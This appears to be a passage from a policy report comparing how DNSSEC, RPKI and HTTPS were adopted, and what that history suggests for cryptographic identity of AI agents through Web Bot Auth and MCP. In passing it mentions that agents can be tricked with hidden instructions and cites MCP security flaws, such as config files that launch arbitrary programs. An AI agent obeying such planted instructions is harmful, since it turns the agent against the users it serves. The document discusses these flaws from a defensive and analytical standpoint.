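| DNSSEC (signed answers to domain name lookups) | January 1997 | March 2005 | 8 years 2 months | 2005, Sweden's .se domain |
| RPKI (certificates for blocks of internet addresses) | June 2004 | February 2012 | 7 years 8 months | 2011, regional address registries |
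| TLS 1.3 (encryption of web connections) | April 2014 | August 2018 | 4 years 4 months | 2016, Cloudflare |
| HTTP Message Signatures | May 2013 | February 2024 | 10 years 9 months | 2017, Mastodon, from an early draft |

DNSSEC had a published standard in 1997, but the early design required a domain such as .com to exchange signatures with the domains beneath it when keys changed, which was unmanageable with millions of them. In the 2005 version, the parent domain publishes only a fingerprint of each child's key. The lack of a workable design therefore held up deployment until 2005. After that, the specification was no longer the main obstacle, but the operators of the root, the top of the name system, signed it only in 2010, and most domains stayed unsigned for years afterward.

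Registries were issuing RPKI certificates about a year before the IETF published the overall architecture, so they can't have been waiting for its publication. Most networks took years longer to start rejecting false routes.

TLS 1.3 is the clearest case of a protocol being widely used before its standard was published. When Google switched on a draft version in Chrome in early 2017, some network filtering equipment broke the connections, and Google switched it off again. The designers then made the protocol look more like the previous version to such equipment. That testing lengthened the standards process, but without it the IETF might have published a protocol that failed on many networks. By the month the standard was published, Facebook reported that more than half of its internet traffic was already using TLS 1.3. This was far easier for Facebook than for most companies because it controlled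 both its apps and its servers.

Web Bot Auth looks more like TLS 1.3 than DNSSEC in this respect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* reports that Google was already testing it in May 2026 with some of the agents on its own infrastructure. The working group adopted the draft four months later. Meunier and Major list 11 client implementations and three server implementations, so operators can already sign requests.

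Publication as an RFC matters more to governments and cautious buyers than to early adopters. Every Internet-Draft carries a notice that it is inappropriate to cite it except as "work in progress", and the current Web Bot Auth draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A regulator would have trouble writing such a draft into a rule. The wait for an RFC therefore probably delays mandates more than it delays the first voluntary deployments.

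### Do competing standards delay adoption?

People working on agent identity often worry that too many groups are writing standards at once. In spring 2026, a W3C community group heard presentations of two more schemes within eight days. W3C's *CCG Atlantic Weekly* minutes of 31 March 2026 describe KYAPay, in which an agent carries a token with verified identity and payment information. The following week's W3C *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026) cover a framework for identity and delegation in MCP.

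Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared the work at the two bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect. For example, one IETF group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, and leaves the authentication of crawlers to Web Bot Auth. According to the IETF's group page, the Web Bot Auth charter excludes programming interfaces, agent-to-agent traffic and the identity of the end user. A shop could therefore sensibly check a Web Bot Auth signature to identify the operator and a separate token to identify the customer.

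The older standards suggest that competition between designs can slow a standard down, but that standards can take years even without it. In the early 2000s, routing security had rival designs from the research company BBN and from Cisco, and the disagreement probably cost time before the IETF settled on RPKI. But DNSSEC took eight years and TLS 1.3 took four, though neither had a serious rival for most of its development.

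The rivalry most likely to delay agent identity is within the Web Bot Auth group, between signatures that name an agent's operator and credentials that keep the operator anonymous. Both serve the same purpose for the same websites. Websites behind an intermediary could rely on the intermediary to support both, but a site that does its own checking has a reason to wait and see which one the large agents use.

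## Why security that depends on others spreads slowly

A website can reasonably wait to see which scheme the large agents will use. But if most websites wait, operators gain little by signing, so the websites keep waiting. Earlier internet security systems had the same problem, and two of them, DNSSEC and RPKI, are old enough to show how it can turn out.

### The threshold model

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, start from the network effect, which means that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. In their model, each party looks at who has adopted so far and joins only if its benefit would exceed its cost. It helps to split the benefit in two. A party then adopts when

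*a* + *g*(*n*) > *c*

where *a* is the benefit it would get if nobody else had adopted, *g*(*n*) is the extra benefit from *n* existing adopters, and *c* is its cost.

Suppose 1,000 companies are considering a security protocol that costs each of them $100 a year, and each company that joins gains another 50 cents a year for every existing adopter. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

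| Companies | Benefit with no other adopters | Existing adopters needed before they join |
|---|---|---|
| 20 banks | $110 | 0 |
| 20 payment firms | $92 | 17 |
| 60 large shops | $70 | 61 |
| 900 small shops | $30 | 141 |

The banks adopt straight away. Having 20 adopters is worth $10 to each company, which is enough for the payment firms to adopt too. With 40 adopters, that benefit rises to $20, but a large shop would still get only $90 of total benefit at a cost of $100. It does not adopt, and adoption stalls at 4%. Yet if all 1,000 companies adopted, even a small shop would get almost $530 of benefit for its $100.

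One way to raise adoption is to lower the cost. At $85, the large shops join but the small ones don't, and adoption stalls at 10%. At $75, everyone joins, so a $10 error in the cost estimate could change a forecast from 10% adoption to 100%.

Another solution is to give adopters a benefit that doesn't depend on whether anyone else adopts. If the protocol also saved each company $25 a year in support calls, every company would join at the original price.

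Recruiting a few more companies can also be enough. If a regulator made 41 of the small shops adopt, there would be 81 adopters. The large shops would then follow, bringing the total to 141, which would be enough for everyone else to adopt. Goldberg (2012), in *Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, calls such a group a seed set and asks how small it can be.

Ozment and Schechter discuss mandates, subsidies, coordinated adoption and bundling with other useful products as ways to get a security protocol adopted. They also suggest designing the protocol so that a single organisation can benefit from using it internally. This worked for SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers, because a company got most of the benefit by switching its own machines. It worked less well for IPsec, a general system for encrypting internet traffic. Companies used IPsec to connect employees to the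 office network, but that gave outsiders no reason to adopt it. Companies could likewise give credentials to all their internal agents without agent identity spreading to the open web.

The IETF's own guidance, drawn from case studies, is similar. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, conclude that the benefits should exceed the costs for every organisation that has to change something, and that early adopters should benefit even if nobody else adopts the protocol. Good technical design had little effect on whether a protocol was initially adopted. They also advise waiting perhaps five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure.

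*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) adds that organizations have an incentive to delay a change when its benefits arrive only after many others have made it. Competitors may also hold back because customers could switch to a rival if the change breaks something for them. It helps if someone gets the rivals to move together, as the Internet Society did when large companies switched on a new version of the internet's addressing system.

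Ozment and Schechter's model may underestimate adoption by large, well-informed companies, because it assumes that companies respond only to what others have already done. They contrast this with an earlier model by Farrell and Saloner, in which identical firms with full information about one another always adopt the better standard, because each can predict what the others will do. Five large agent operators might have nearly that much information about one another, far more than a thousand shops would.

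Another simplification is that every adopter in the example is worth the same 50 cents. On the real internet, some adopters are worth as much as thousands of others.

### Why authentication is harder still

Ozment and Schechter use email to illustrate a further problem with signing. Bob checks signatures and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. It could be a forgery, or Alice might not sign her email. If Bob accepts unsigned messages, the signatures hardly protect him, but if he rejects them, he loses touch with everyone who doesn't sign.

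A shop has to make the same choice about agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it makes $10,000 a year in profit from agents' honest orders and loses $1,500 a year to fraud in unsigned ones. If signed orders bring in 20% of that profit, refusing all unsigned orders would cost $8,000 to prevent $1,500 of fraud. Refusal pays only when signed orders bring in more than 85%. Milder measures, such as an extra check on large unsigned orders, could pay much earlier. But the share of shops that refuse unsigned orders will probably lag well behind the share of agents that sign, because a shop can't afford to refuse them until enough agents sign.

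As a remedy, Ozment and Schechter propose that senders announce that they always sign their messages. If Bob can look up a trustworthy statement from Alice that she always signs, he can throw away unsigned messages in her name and still accept unsigned messages from others. An agent operator could publish the same kind of statement to protect its name from impostors, but this would do nothing about an agent that gives no name or passes for a human customer.

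### DNSSEC and the people it needed

Before a browser can open a website, a server called a resolver has to look up the site's numeric address in the domain name system. The user's internet provider often runs the resolver. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant false addresses in a resolver's memory, and the resolver would pass them on to its users. DNSSEC lets the owner of a domain sign its records so that resolvers can detect false ones.

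The resolver needs a chain of signatures. It starts with the root's public key, which comes with the resolver's software. The root signs the key of .com, .com signs the key of example.com, and example.com signs the site's address. If .com didn't sign, the owner of example.com couldn't complete the chain.

| Party | What it has to do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Root operator and registries such as .com's | Sign their own records and vouch for keys below them | Some protection if an attacker changes records on their servers |
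| Registrar, which sells domain names | Pass the owner's key details to the registry | Little, unless customers ask for it |
| Domain owner or its hosting company | Sign records and replace keys | Protection for visitors whose resolvers check |
| Resolver operator | Check signatures | Protection for its users, and complaints when a signature is wrong |
| User | Nothing | Protection that most applications don't show |

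Several of these parties pay for somebody else's security. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter cited a study in which full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needed. They still expected a US government mandate, subsidised software and bundled products to be enough for widespread adoption by those who would benefit, but did not say how long it would take.

### Twenty years of signing and checking

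DNSSEC signing has spread slowly. According to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, 7% of domains had a complete chain in 2025, twenty years after the workable version of the standard. Osterweil's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2026) reports that the number of signed delegations grew by about 795,000 between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. With roughly 380 million domains worldwide, that is about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would take around 80 years to get from 7% to half of all domains.

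Checking DNSSEC signatures has spread further than signing. About a third of users had a resolver that checked signatures in 2024, and 36% did in 2025. A speaker at the *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2026) gave a figure of 35% for the end of February 2026, so checking may have levelled off. Huston (2025), in *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, explains that this measurement counts users behind checking resolvers, not resolvers or signed names. One internet provider can therefore add millions of users to the count by turning on checking, while signing mostly has to happen domain by domain.

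DNSSEC protects a lookup only when the name is signed and the resolver checks the signature, and very few lookups meet both conditions. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) found that 3.2% of lookups were for signed names and multiplied this by the third of users whose resolvers checked signatures, estimating that about 1% of lookups were protected. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), using Cloudflare data, reports that 9.9% of lookups were for signed names but only 0.57% were validated end to end. This doesn't show that protection fell, because the 0.57% was measured rather than calculated by multiplication. Multiplying the 2026 figures the same way would give about 3.5%.

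Technical skill doesn't explain which organisations sign their domains with DNSSEC. In August 2026, Ramil Mastiyev of Huawei tested 905 domains from twelve sectors for *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story*, published by CircleID. About 34% of the government domains were signed, even without those covered by the US government's mandate, compared with 20% for the largest cloud companies and 3% for sports brands. The samples are small and contain mostly prominent organisations, so they are weak evidence about domains in general. But if a lack of engineers were the main obstacle, the cloud companies should have come first. Mastiyev suspects that signing gets done where somebody has made it part of their job.

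### Discounts, automation and outages

The registries for Sweden's .se and the Netherlands' .nl gave registrars a discount on each signed domain, and by 2017 about half of the domains under each were signed, compared with around 1% under .com. Droz (2024) wrote on a mailing list that the number of signed Swiss domains had risen dramatically, without any problems, since Switzerland introduced a similar discount.

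A small discount works because it goes to companies that manage many domains. The owner of one domain wouldn't learn to manage keys to save less than a euro a year, but a hosting company with 200,000 domains can write the software once and collect the discount on all of them, without most of the owners needing to know. Bulk adoption is also a reason for caution about the results, since some of those domains may have hardly any visitors.

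Automation further reduces the effort of signing. Without it, replacing a domain's main key means sending new details to the registrar and waiting for the old ones to expire everywhere, and a mistake in the order or timing can take the site offline. Several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, now collect the new details automatically and check them against the old key. The registry for .com can't do this until ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, approves it. The IETF has published guidelines to help ICANN decide. APNIC notes that .com contains 42% of all domains, so the effort of signing for the largest group of owners now depends largely on ICANN's approval.

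Fear of outages has also discouraged people from signing their domains, with good reason. In September 2021, Slack, the workplace chat company, tried to sign slack.com, ran into errors and withdrew its key details from .com. Many resolvers had already saved those details, which they could keep for up to a day. They still required valid signatures and, without them, didn't give users the site's address. The new IETF guidelines recommend that resolvers keep the details for only 5 to 15 minutes after any change, so that the owner can undo a mistake quickly.

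Signing a domain can cause problems even when the owner does it correctly. Lian, Rescorla and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* that signing makes a domain safer for visitors whose resolvers check signatures, but unreachable for some visitors whose resolvers have bugs. The root operators had a similar worry when they postponed the first replacement of the root's main key from 2017 to 2018. According to ICANN, they did so because data showed that many resolver operators hadn't installed the new key. Verisign, which runs .com and helps to manage the root, scheduled the second replacement for October 2026.

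A manager who is judged on uptime will often leave a domain unsigned, because signing it brings a small risk of an outage that everyone notices and blames on the owner. Leaving it unsigned also carries a small risk, but of an attack that the owner may never notice.

### Is DNSSEC worth deploying?

People have argued about this for nearly as long as they have tried to deploy it. *Against against DNS* (Gutmann, 2025) traces the dispute to a series of essays from 2007.

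Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, made the economic case against DNSSEC in the 2024 APNIC essay. He argues that HTTPS is more useful because a browser that has checked a site's certificate knows it has reached the right site, so it doesn't much matter how it got the address. The site and the browser also do the work themselves and get the benefit. With DNSSEC, many third parties bear costs, and an application usually can't tell whether anyone checked the DNS answer, so it still has to check the site itself. Huston noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook had left their most heavily used domains unsigned. In an earlier talk, *To DNSSEC or Not to DNSSEC* (2023), he contrasted these companies with bodies that require signing, including the US government.

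A defender in the mailing-list thread *Against against DNS* replied that the old objections made more sense before the operators signed the root in 2010 and before there was a standard for publishing other keys in signed records. Huston's argument also has a gap, which he partly concedes. Certificate authorities often check that an applicant controls a domain by looking up a record in the domain name system. An attacker who can forge that lookup may be able to get a real certificate for somebody else's site, which the browser would then accept.

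That is a good reason for certificate authorities to check signatures and for banks to sign their domains, but a much weaker reason for a bakery to sign its own. DNSSEC may have stalled partly because signing is not worth it for most domain owners.

Web Bot Auth compares fairly well because it needs only an operator that signs its requests and a website that checks the signatures, with no registry or internet provider in between. One operator and one website can start using it right away, and both can benefit. The IETF's guidance recommends this kind of incremental start.

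### RPKI and the large networks

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. For most of its history, networks accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. Its upstream provider, PCCW, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world, and many people could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

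With RPKI, the organisation that holds a block of addresses gets a certificate for it and signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Suppose a university holds the addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255 and signs a statement naming its own network, number 64500. When another network receives a route to those addresses, it compares the route's origin with the statement. The route is valid if its origin is 64500, but if its origin is 64511, it is invalid and a network that filters will drop it. If the university had signed nothing, the result would be "not found", and the network would normally accept the route.

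In RPKI, as in DNSSEC, some parties sign and others check. The university gains nothing from its statement until other networks filter, and filtering achieves little until address holders have signed. RPKI has still spread much further than DNSSEC, although the threshold model would predict another stall. Osterweil showed that in March 2026 about 61% of IPv4 routes were valid, about 38% had no statement, and just under 1% were invalid.

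Signing was easier here because the regional address registries let holders create a statement on a web page and managed the keys for them. There were also far fewer parties to persuade. The largest difference was probably in filtering. AT&T began dropping invalid routes from neighbouring networks in 2019, and NTT, Telia and other big carriers followed in 2020. These companies carry traffic between thousands of smaller networks, so when one of them drops a false route, every customer that relies on it for that route is protected without doing anything. If YouTube had signed a statement and PCCW had checked its customer's announcement in 2008, the false route would have been less likely to spread beyond Pakistan.

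So one large carrier that filters protects the university more than a thousand small networks that do. The threshold model's 50-cent assumption fails here, in a way that helps security. The protection is also hard to measure, because networks don't have to announce that they filter, and a network that doesn't filter may be partly protected by a carrier that does. A simple count of filtering networks would therefore understate the protection.

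Networks still can't safely drop the 38% of routes without a statement, because nearly all of them are legitimate, so an attacker can use those addresses much as before. Bob has the same problem with unsigned email. False routes also still spread among networks that don't filter. Even a network that filters can lose traffic to a false route if it hands the traffic to a neighbour that accepted the false route.

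The statements also cover only the origin of a route. An attacker with network 64511 can falsely announce a path through 64511 to 64500, and the origin check will pass. Standards for protecting the rest of the path exist or are in progress, but they need cooperation from many more networks along the path, and hardly anyone uses them. RPKI came to cover more than half of all routes partly because its designers settled for the easier part of the problem. It catches accidents like Pakistan Telecom's very well but is less effective against a careful attacker.

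### Will agent protocols repeat this history?

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) warned in October that agent protocols might repeat the internet's security problems. The internet's designers built it for a small community of researchers who trusted one another, and left security for later. By the time it was needed, millions of people depended on the insecure protocols. The paper divides the resulting obstacles into practical ones, such as the cost of changing equipment without breaking old software, and economic ones, where no single party gains enough by moving first. It identifies both kinds in DNSSEC and RPKI, and expects them with agent protocols too. If developers neglect security while the protocols are young, it argues, the systems will build up a "security deficit" that becomes more expensive to repair with each new user.

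The main example is MCP, which is growing much faster than the internet did. By February 2026, about 15 months after its release, MCP had over 70,000 potential servers. The internet took about two decades to reach that many hosts.

Bucknall and colleagues give MCP's automatic registration of clients as one of two early signs of trouble. MCP's developers have deprecated it but still allow it so that older systems keep working. In a study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, Zhou and colleagues tested MCP servers that required authorisation and found a flaw in this registration on 96.6% of them.

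The second concerns MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. In April 2026, the security company OX Security showed that MCP's official software passes a launch command from a configuration file directly to the operating system, so an attacker who can change the file can run any program. One proposed fix was to launch only verified servers, each with a published description. Anthropic replied that MCP's design treats the configuration file as trusted, so application developers are responsible for protecting it. The fix would also have broken the way every existing local server starts.

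Bucknall and colleagues say they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that MCP already has one. They also point out that some of the worst weaknesses lie in the agents, which attackers can trick with hidden instructions, and better protocols won't fix those. For the weaknesses that protocols can fix, they suggest copying what eventually worked for HTTPS: free tools, warnings by default and requirements from large buyers.

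They go further and call the internet's difficulties a lower bound for what agent protocols could face. This seems too strong for agent identity, because some of the work should be easier for agents than it was for the early internet.

Cryptographic identity for AI agents requires far fewer parties to act than DNSSEC, which needed action from millions of domain owners. A handful of companies run the most widely used agents, and each can start signing through a software update on its own servers. A handful of intermediaries can check signatures for many websites. This is closer to RPKI, where a few carriers protected thousands of networks. The companies also already meet through the foundation that hosts MCP, which gives most of the seats on its governing board to its eight top-tier members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare. Farrell and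 Saloner's more hopeful model might apply under these conditions.

Bucknall and colleagues see this concentration of power mainly as a problem of legitimacy. MCP's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life, and the wider community cannot remove them. But Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that it could help security to concentrate power, since a few people could then impose security measures. Those people could also refuse measures that didn't suit their employers.

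DNSSEC gives some reason to take that risk seriously. Companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft left their biggest domains unsigned, though they had the skill and money to sign them. Having a few powerful companies in charge speeds up adoption only if those companies expect to gain from it.

Some agent operators may expect to lose by signing their agents' requests, because signing makes those requests easier to block, whereas a domain owner who signs correctly or a university that signs a statement about its addresses doesn't give anyone a new reason to turn visitors away. Amazon went to court to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent, so Perplexity would have had little reason to help Amazon identify that agent's requests. In the threshold model, such an operator's benefit from signing could be negative when no one else has adopted it, and a cheaper signing tool wouldn't change that.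 Websites would have to offer something in return, such as faster access or fewer challenges.

Unlike the big web agents, tens of thousands of MCP servers belong to small developers, some of whom have moved on to other projects. These developers are more like domain owners than like AT&T. Many of the servers use the same official software, so a fix to that software can reach a lot of them at once, but not if it requires each developer to publish or change something, as the OX Security proposal did.

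The history suggests that on the open web, signing could spread quickly once a few large operators see a benefit, and checking could spread quickly through the intermediaries. Sites will be slower to refuse unsigned agents. If operators who sign bring in 80% of the $10,000 a year that the shop makes from agents' orders, turning away the rest would still cost the shop $2,000 to prevent $1,500 of fraud.

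## How HTTPS became the default

HTTPS spread far more widely than DNSSEC. It proves a site's name to the browser and also encrypts the traffic between them. Netscape, an early browser company, introduced it in the mid-1990s to protect card payments and passwords. Twenty years later, most page loads were still unencrypted, but within about five more years nearly all of them used HTTPS.

### From a third of page loads to nearly all

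*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads using HTTPS in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by around 2020. The share has barely risen since.

Websites moved later. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) combined usage data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of about a million sites. More than half of desktop browsing already used HTTPS, but only 10% of the sites sent visitors to HTTPS by default. The table's 2026 figures are site counts from W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element broken down by ranking* (2026) and Cloudflare traffic data from TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

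| Date | Traffic over HTTPS | Sites that default to HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% of Chrome page loads | – |
| April 2016 | – | 5% of the top million |
| February 2017 | Over half of desktop page loads | 10% of the top million |
| Around 2020 | 95–99% of Chrome page loads | – |
| Mid-2026 | 98.9% of people's requests | 93.6% of the top million, 90.1% of all sites |

The two columns differ because a count of page loads gives popular sites more weight, while a count of sites weights all sites equally. In February 2017, 44% of the top 100 sites outside Google defaulted to HTTPS, more than four times the share for the top million. Abandoned sites further lower the share of all sites that use HTTPS. SIDN's *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* reports that only 48% of all websites under the Dutch domain .nl had valid certificates.

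Page loads are also an imperfect measure of what people do. In an example from Felt and colleagues, two people search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted pages. One opens each page in a new tab, so Google loads only once and 10% of the page loads use HTTPS. The other goes back to Google after each page, which reloads Google each time, so about 50% of the page loads use HTTPS.

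Firefox's figures also depend on the counting method. According to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, Firefox's worldwide HTTPS share has been around 80% for years. But Attack & Defense (2025), a Firefox security blog, found that only 7.9% of page loads stayed on HTTP, and 5.5 percentage points of that were pages on local networks, such as a home router's settings page. A certificate authority can't issue a certificate for a local address like 192.168.0.1, because different homes use it for different devices.

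### Free certificates and automatic issuance

In 2015, the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt* (2019). Installing a certificate could take an administrator more than an hour, and the work had to be repeated when it expired. About 20% of certificates expired before their owners renewed them. A 2013 study found that 13% were set up so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

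Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates and no human involvement in issuing them. It uses a protocol called ACME. To get a certificate for shop.example:

1. The web server's software creates an account key and registers it with the authority.
2. It orders a certificate for shop.example.
3. The authority replies with a random value.
4. The software puts a file containing that value at a fixed address on the site.
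5. The authority fetches the file, which shows that the applicant controls the site.
6. The software sends the site's public key, and the authority issues the certificate.

The software renews a certificate by ordering another one. Let's Encrypt limited its certificates to 90 days, partly to make manual renewal tedious enough that administrators would automate it. This seems to have worked. In early 2019, 2.2% of the popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

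Free certificates alone weren't enough. Another authority, StartCom, had offered them for non-commercial use since 2011. Aas and colleagues argue that automation and free certificates depended on each other. Let's Encrypt couldn't have given away hundreds of millions of certificates if staff had to check each one, because ISRG's whole budget was about $3 million in 2018. A hosting company couldn't easily have automated certificates for all its customers if it had to pay for each one.

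Let's Encrypt deserves much of the credit for the growth in sites using HTTPS. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from 62,142 to 20,362, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from zero to 30,229. Some of those sites had switched from another certificate authority, so not all of them were new to HTTPS. Felt and colleagues also credited Let's Encrypt for growth among smaller sites, but their paper isn't fully independent evidence, because Richard Barnes worked on both papers and helped build Let's Encrypt.

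Let's Encrypt explains much less of the growth in encrypted page loads. In 2019, its certificates secured under 4% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. The biggest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere, and the $178 price had never stopped them from using HTTPS.

### What moved the big sites

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, showed that intelligence agencies were collecting enormous amounts of internet traffic. Felt and colleagues write that many large sites switched to HTTPS after surveillance and tampering became public. The disclosures probably explain why large companies started to care about HTTPS, but they explain the timing of its growth less well. Among the top 100 non-Google sites, the share defaulting to HTTPS rose from 24% to 44% between February 2016 and February 2017, about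 three years after the leaks.

Felt and colleagues attribute that year's rise to public demand and new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. One of these, the service worker, lets a web page keep working when the user is offline. A site that wanted to use it had to adopt HTTPS, whatever its competitors did. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues also say in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025) that withholding powerful features from sites without HTTPS put pressure on their owners.

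The evidence is weakest for search ranking as a cause of HTTPS adoption. Google gave HTTPS sites a small ranking advantage, which it called "a very lightweight signal". Kerschbaumer and colleagues say only that this "presumably" helped. None of these studies separates the effect of ranking from other changes at the time, including a US government order that federal sites use HTTPS.

### Browser warnings came late

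Chrome and Firefox began warning people about entering passwords and card numbers on HTTP pages in early 2017, just as Felt and colleagues finished collecting their data. Most of the growth they measured therefore came before the warnings. Chrome later labeled all HTTP pages "Not Secure", which may have contributed to later growth.

DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the label was weak. Users often missed it, and it appeared only after the browser had connected, when an attacker could already have read or changed the data. But while much of the web still used HTTP, a stronger warning would have made the browser very unpleasant to use.

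Google released Chrome 154 on 22 September 2026 with a stricter default, according to 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). By late October, Chrome was asking all users for permission before making an insecure connection to a public site, unless they had turned the setting off. It doesn't repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly. In an earlier test, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

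Google waited until very little HTTP traffic remained before making Chrome refuse it by default. A shop that would lose too much business by turning away unsigned agents has the same reason to wait.

Most people keep the default setting. Chrome had offered the stricter setting as an option since 2022, and Firefox had a similar one. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that only about two million Firefox users ever switched it on, and about a third of them switched it off again.

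### Hosting companies switched it on for everyone

Site owners behave much the same way, so hosting companies mattered a lot. By 2019, around 200 of them had built Let's Encrypt into their services. About half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a plugin for cPanel, a control panel that many hosts give their customers. One hosting group, Unified Layer, hosted 27% of the live sites using Let's Encrypt.

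In May 2026, 99.4% of sites hosted by Shopify defaulted to HTTPS, compared with 89.9% of all sites, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element* (2026). SIDN found that medium-sized sites did worst on HTTPS. Large sites have staff to set it up and small ones tend to use bulk hosts that supply it, but a medium-sized site often runs on its own server and gets less attention.

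Content delivery networks could act even faster, because visitors connect to the network's servers instead of the site's own. Cloudflare turned on HTTPS for all its customers in 2014, including those on its free plan. The owner of a small blog didn't have to install a certificate.

### Why one side could act alone

When a site adopted HTTPS in 2016, its visitors' browsers could already check its certificate, as browsers had done for two decades. The site got the full benefit on the first day, even if no other site adopted. In the threshold model, almost all of the benefit was in *a*, the part that doesn't depend on other adopters, and Let's Encrypt then cut the cost *c* to nearly nothing. A site could also keep answering HTTP requests during the change, so it didn't have to lose visitors with old links or old software.

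Let's Encrypt needed browsers to trust it. New authorities can wait years for that, because old phones and computers keep old lists of trusted authorities. Buying an existing authority's trusted key would have cost an estimated $1–8 million. Instead, an established authority called IdenTrust vouched for Let's Encrypt, so its certificates worked in nearly every browser immediately. All the major root programmes had accepted Let's Encrypt's own key by August 2018, almost three years after Let's Encrypt opened.

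Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 standard that lets sites publish their keys in DNSSEC-signed records. DANE was no use to websites until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it while hardly any websites used it. By 2019, no major browser supported it.

### What agent identity can copy

Agent identity starts from the opposite position, because an operator can begin signing tomorrow but can't count on the websites its agents visit to check the signatures. It would therefore be most useful to copy what Cloudflare did in 2014, but for checking signatures. If the large intermediaries verified agent signatures for all their customers by default, much of the web could recognise an operator's agents as soon as the operator started signing.

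Agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, could do what the cPanel plugin did for HTTPS if they signed requests by default. The framework could create the key, sign each request and replace the key on schedule, so even a developer who had never heard of Web Bot Auth could release an agent that signs. A new version of ACME is less necessary, because ACME can already renew the web certificate that Web Bot Auth relies on.

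An agent on somebody's laptop usually has no web domain, so a stranger has nothing to check. Home routers had a similar problem. AVM, which makes the Fritz!Box router, gives each device a name under myfritz.net and automatically gets a Let's Encrypt certificate for it. The maker of an agent framework could do this for laptop agents, but giving each user a separate permanent name would let websites track them.

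If websites rewarded signed agents, for example with automated checkout, the reward would work like the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS sites. An operator that signed its agents would benefit even if its competitors didn't.

Browser warnings are much harder to copy. A browser can always detect an unencrypted connection, but a shop may not be able to tell that an unsigned visitor is an agent. A shop that challenges an unsigned agent also risks losing its own sale, whereas Chrome protects its own user by warning about an HTTP site, and the site bears most of the loss if the user leaves.

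Old automated clients may also be slow to change. In the 2026 Cloudflare data, 87.8% of bot requests used HTTPS, compared with 98.9% of human requests. Browsers update themselves and try HTTPS first, while a script written in 2014 may keep requesting the same HTTP address until it breaks. Agents built on a maintained framework should change faster than such scripts, but abandoned agents will probably keep sending unsigned requests for years.

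The five years of rapid growth make a tempting forecast for agents, but HTTPS had its checking side in place before they began.

### Who controls the defaults

Whoever sets a default for millions of sites gains a lot of power over them. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, found Let's Encrypt certificates on 52.6% of the sites it covered. In 2019, nearly all HTTPS sites under Iran's .ir domain used Let's Encrypt, and few other authorities would issue certificates for them, so those sites would have had trouble finding a replacement if Let's Encrypt had stopped serving them.

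Browser makers have even more power. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, announced that Chrome would stop trusting one type of key used by certificate authorities on 15 March 2027. Affected sites have just over three months to get new certificates before Chrome starts showing visitors a full-page warning, so site owners who disagree have little choice but to comply.

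Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that signed agents are heading the same way, with Cloudflare in charge. To be recognised by Cloudflare as a "Verified Bot" or "Signed Agent", an operator has to apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes inactive agents. A large AI company can easily meet these conditions, but a new or specialised agent may not have enough traffic to qualify and may struggle to get it without recognition.

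The history of HTTPS is somewhat reassuring because small sites gained more than they lost when a few companies switched it on for most of the web. Let's Encrypt had little room to favour some sites over others, because it issued certificates automatically to almost anyone who could prove control of a domain, apart from some people and governments under US sanctions. It once checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites but later stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that certificate authorities are badly placed to police what websites publish. Let's Encrypt's protocol for issuing certificates, ACME, is also an open standard, so other authorities can offer the same service.

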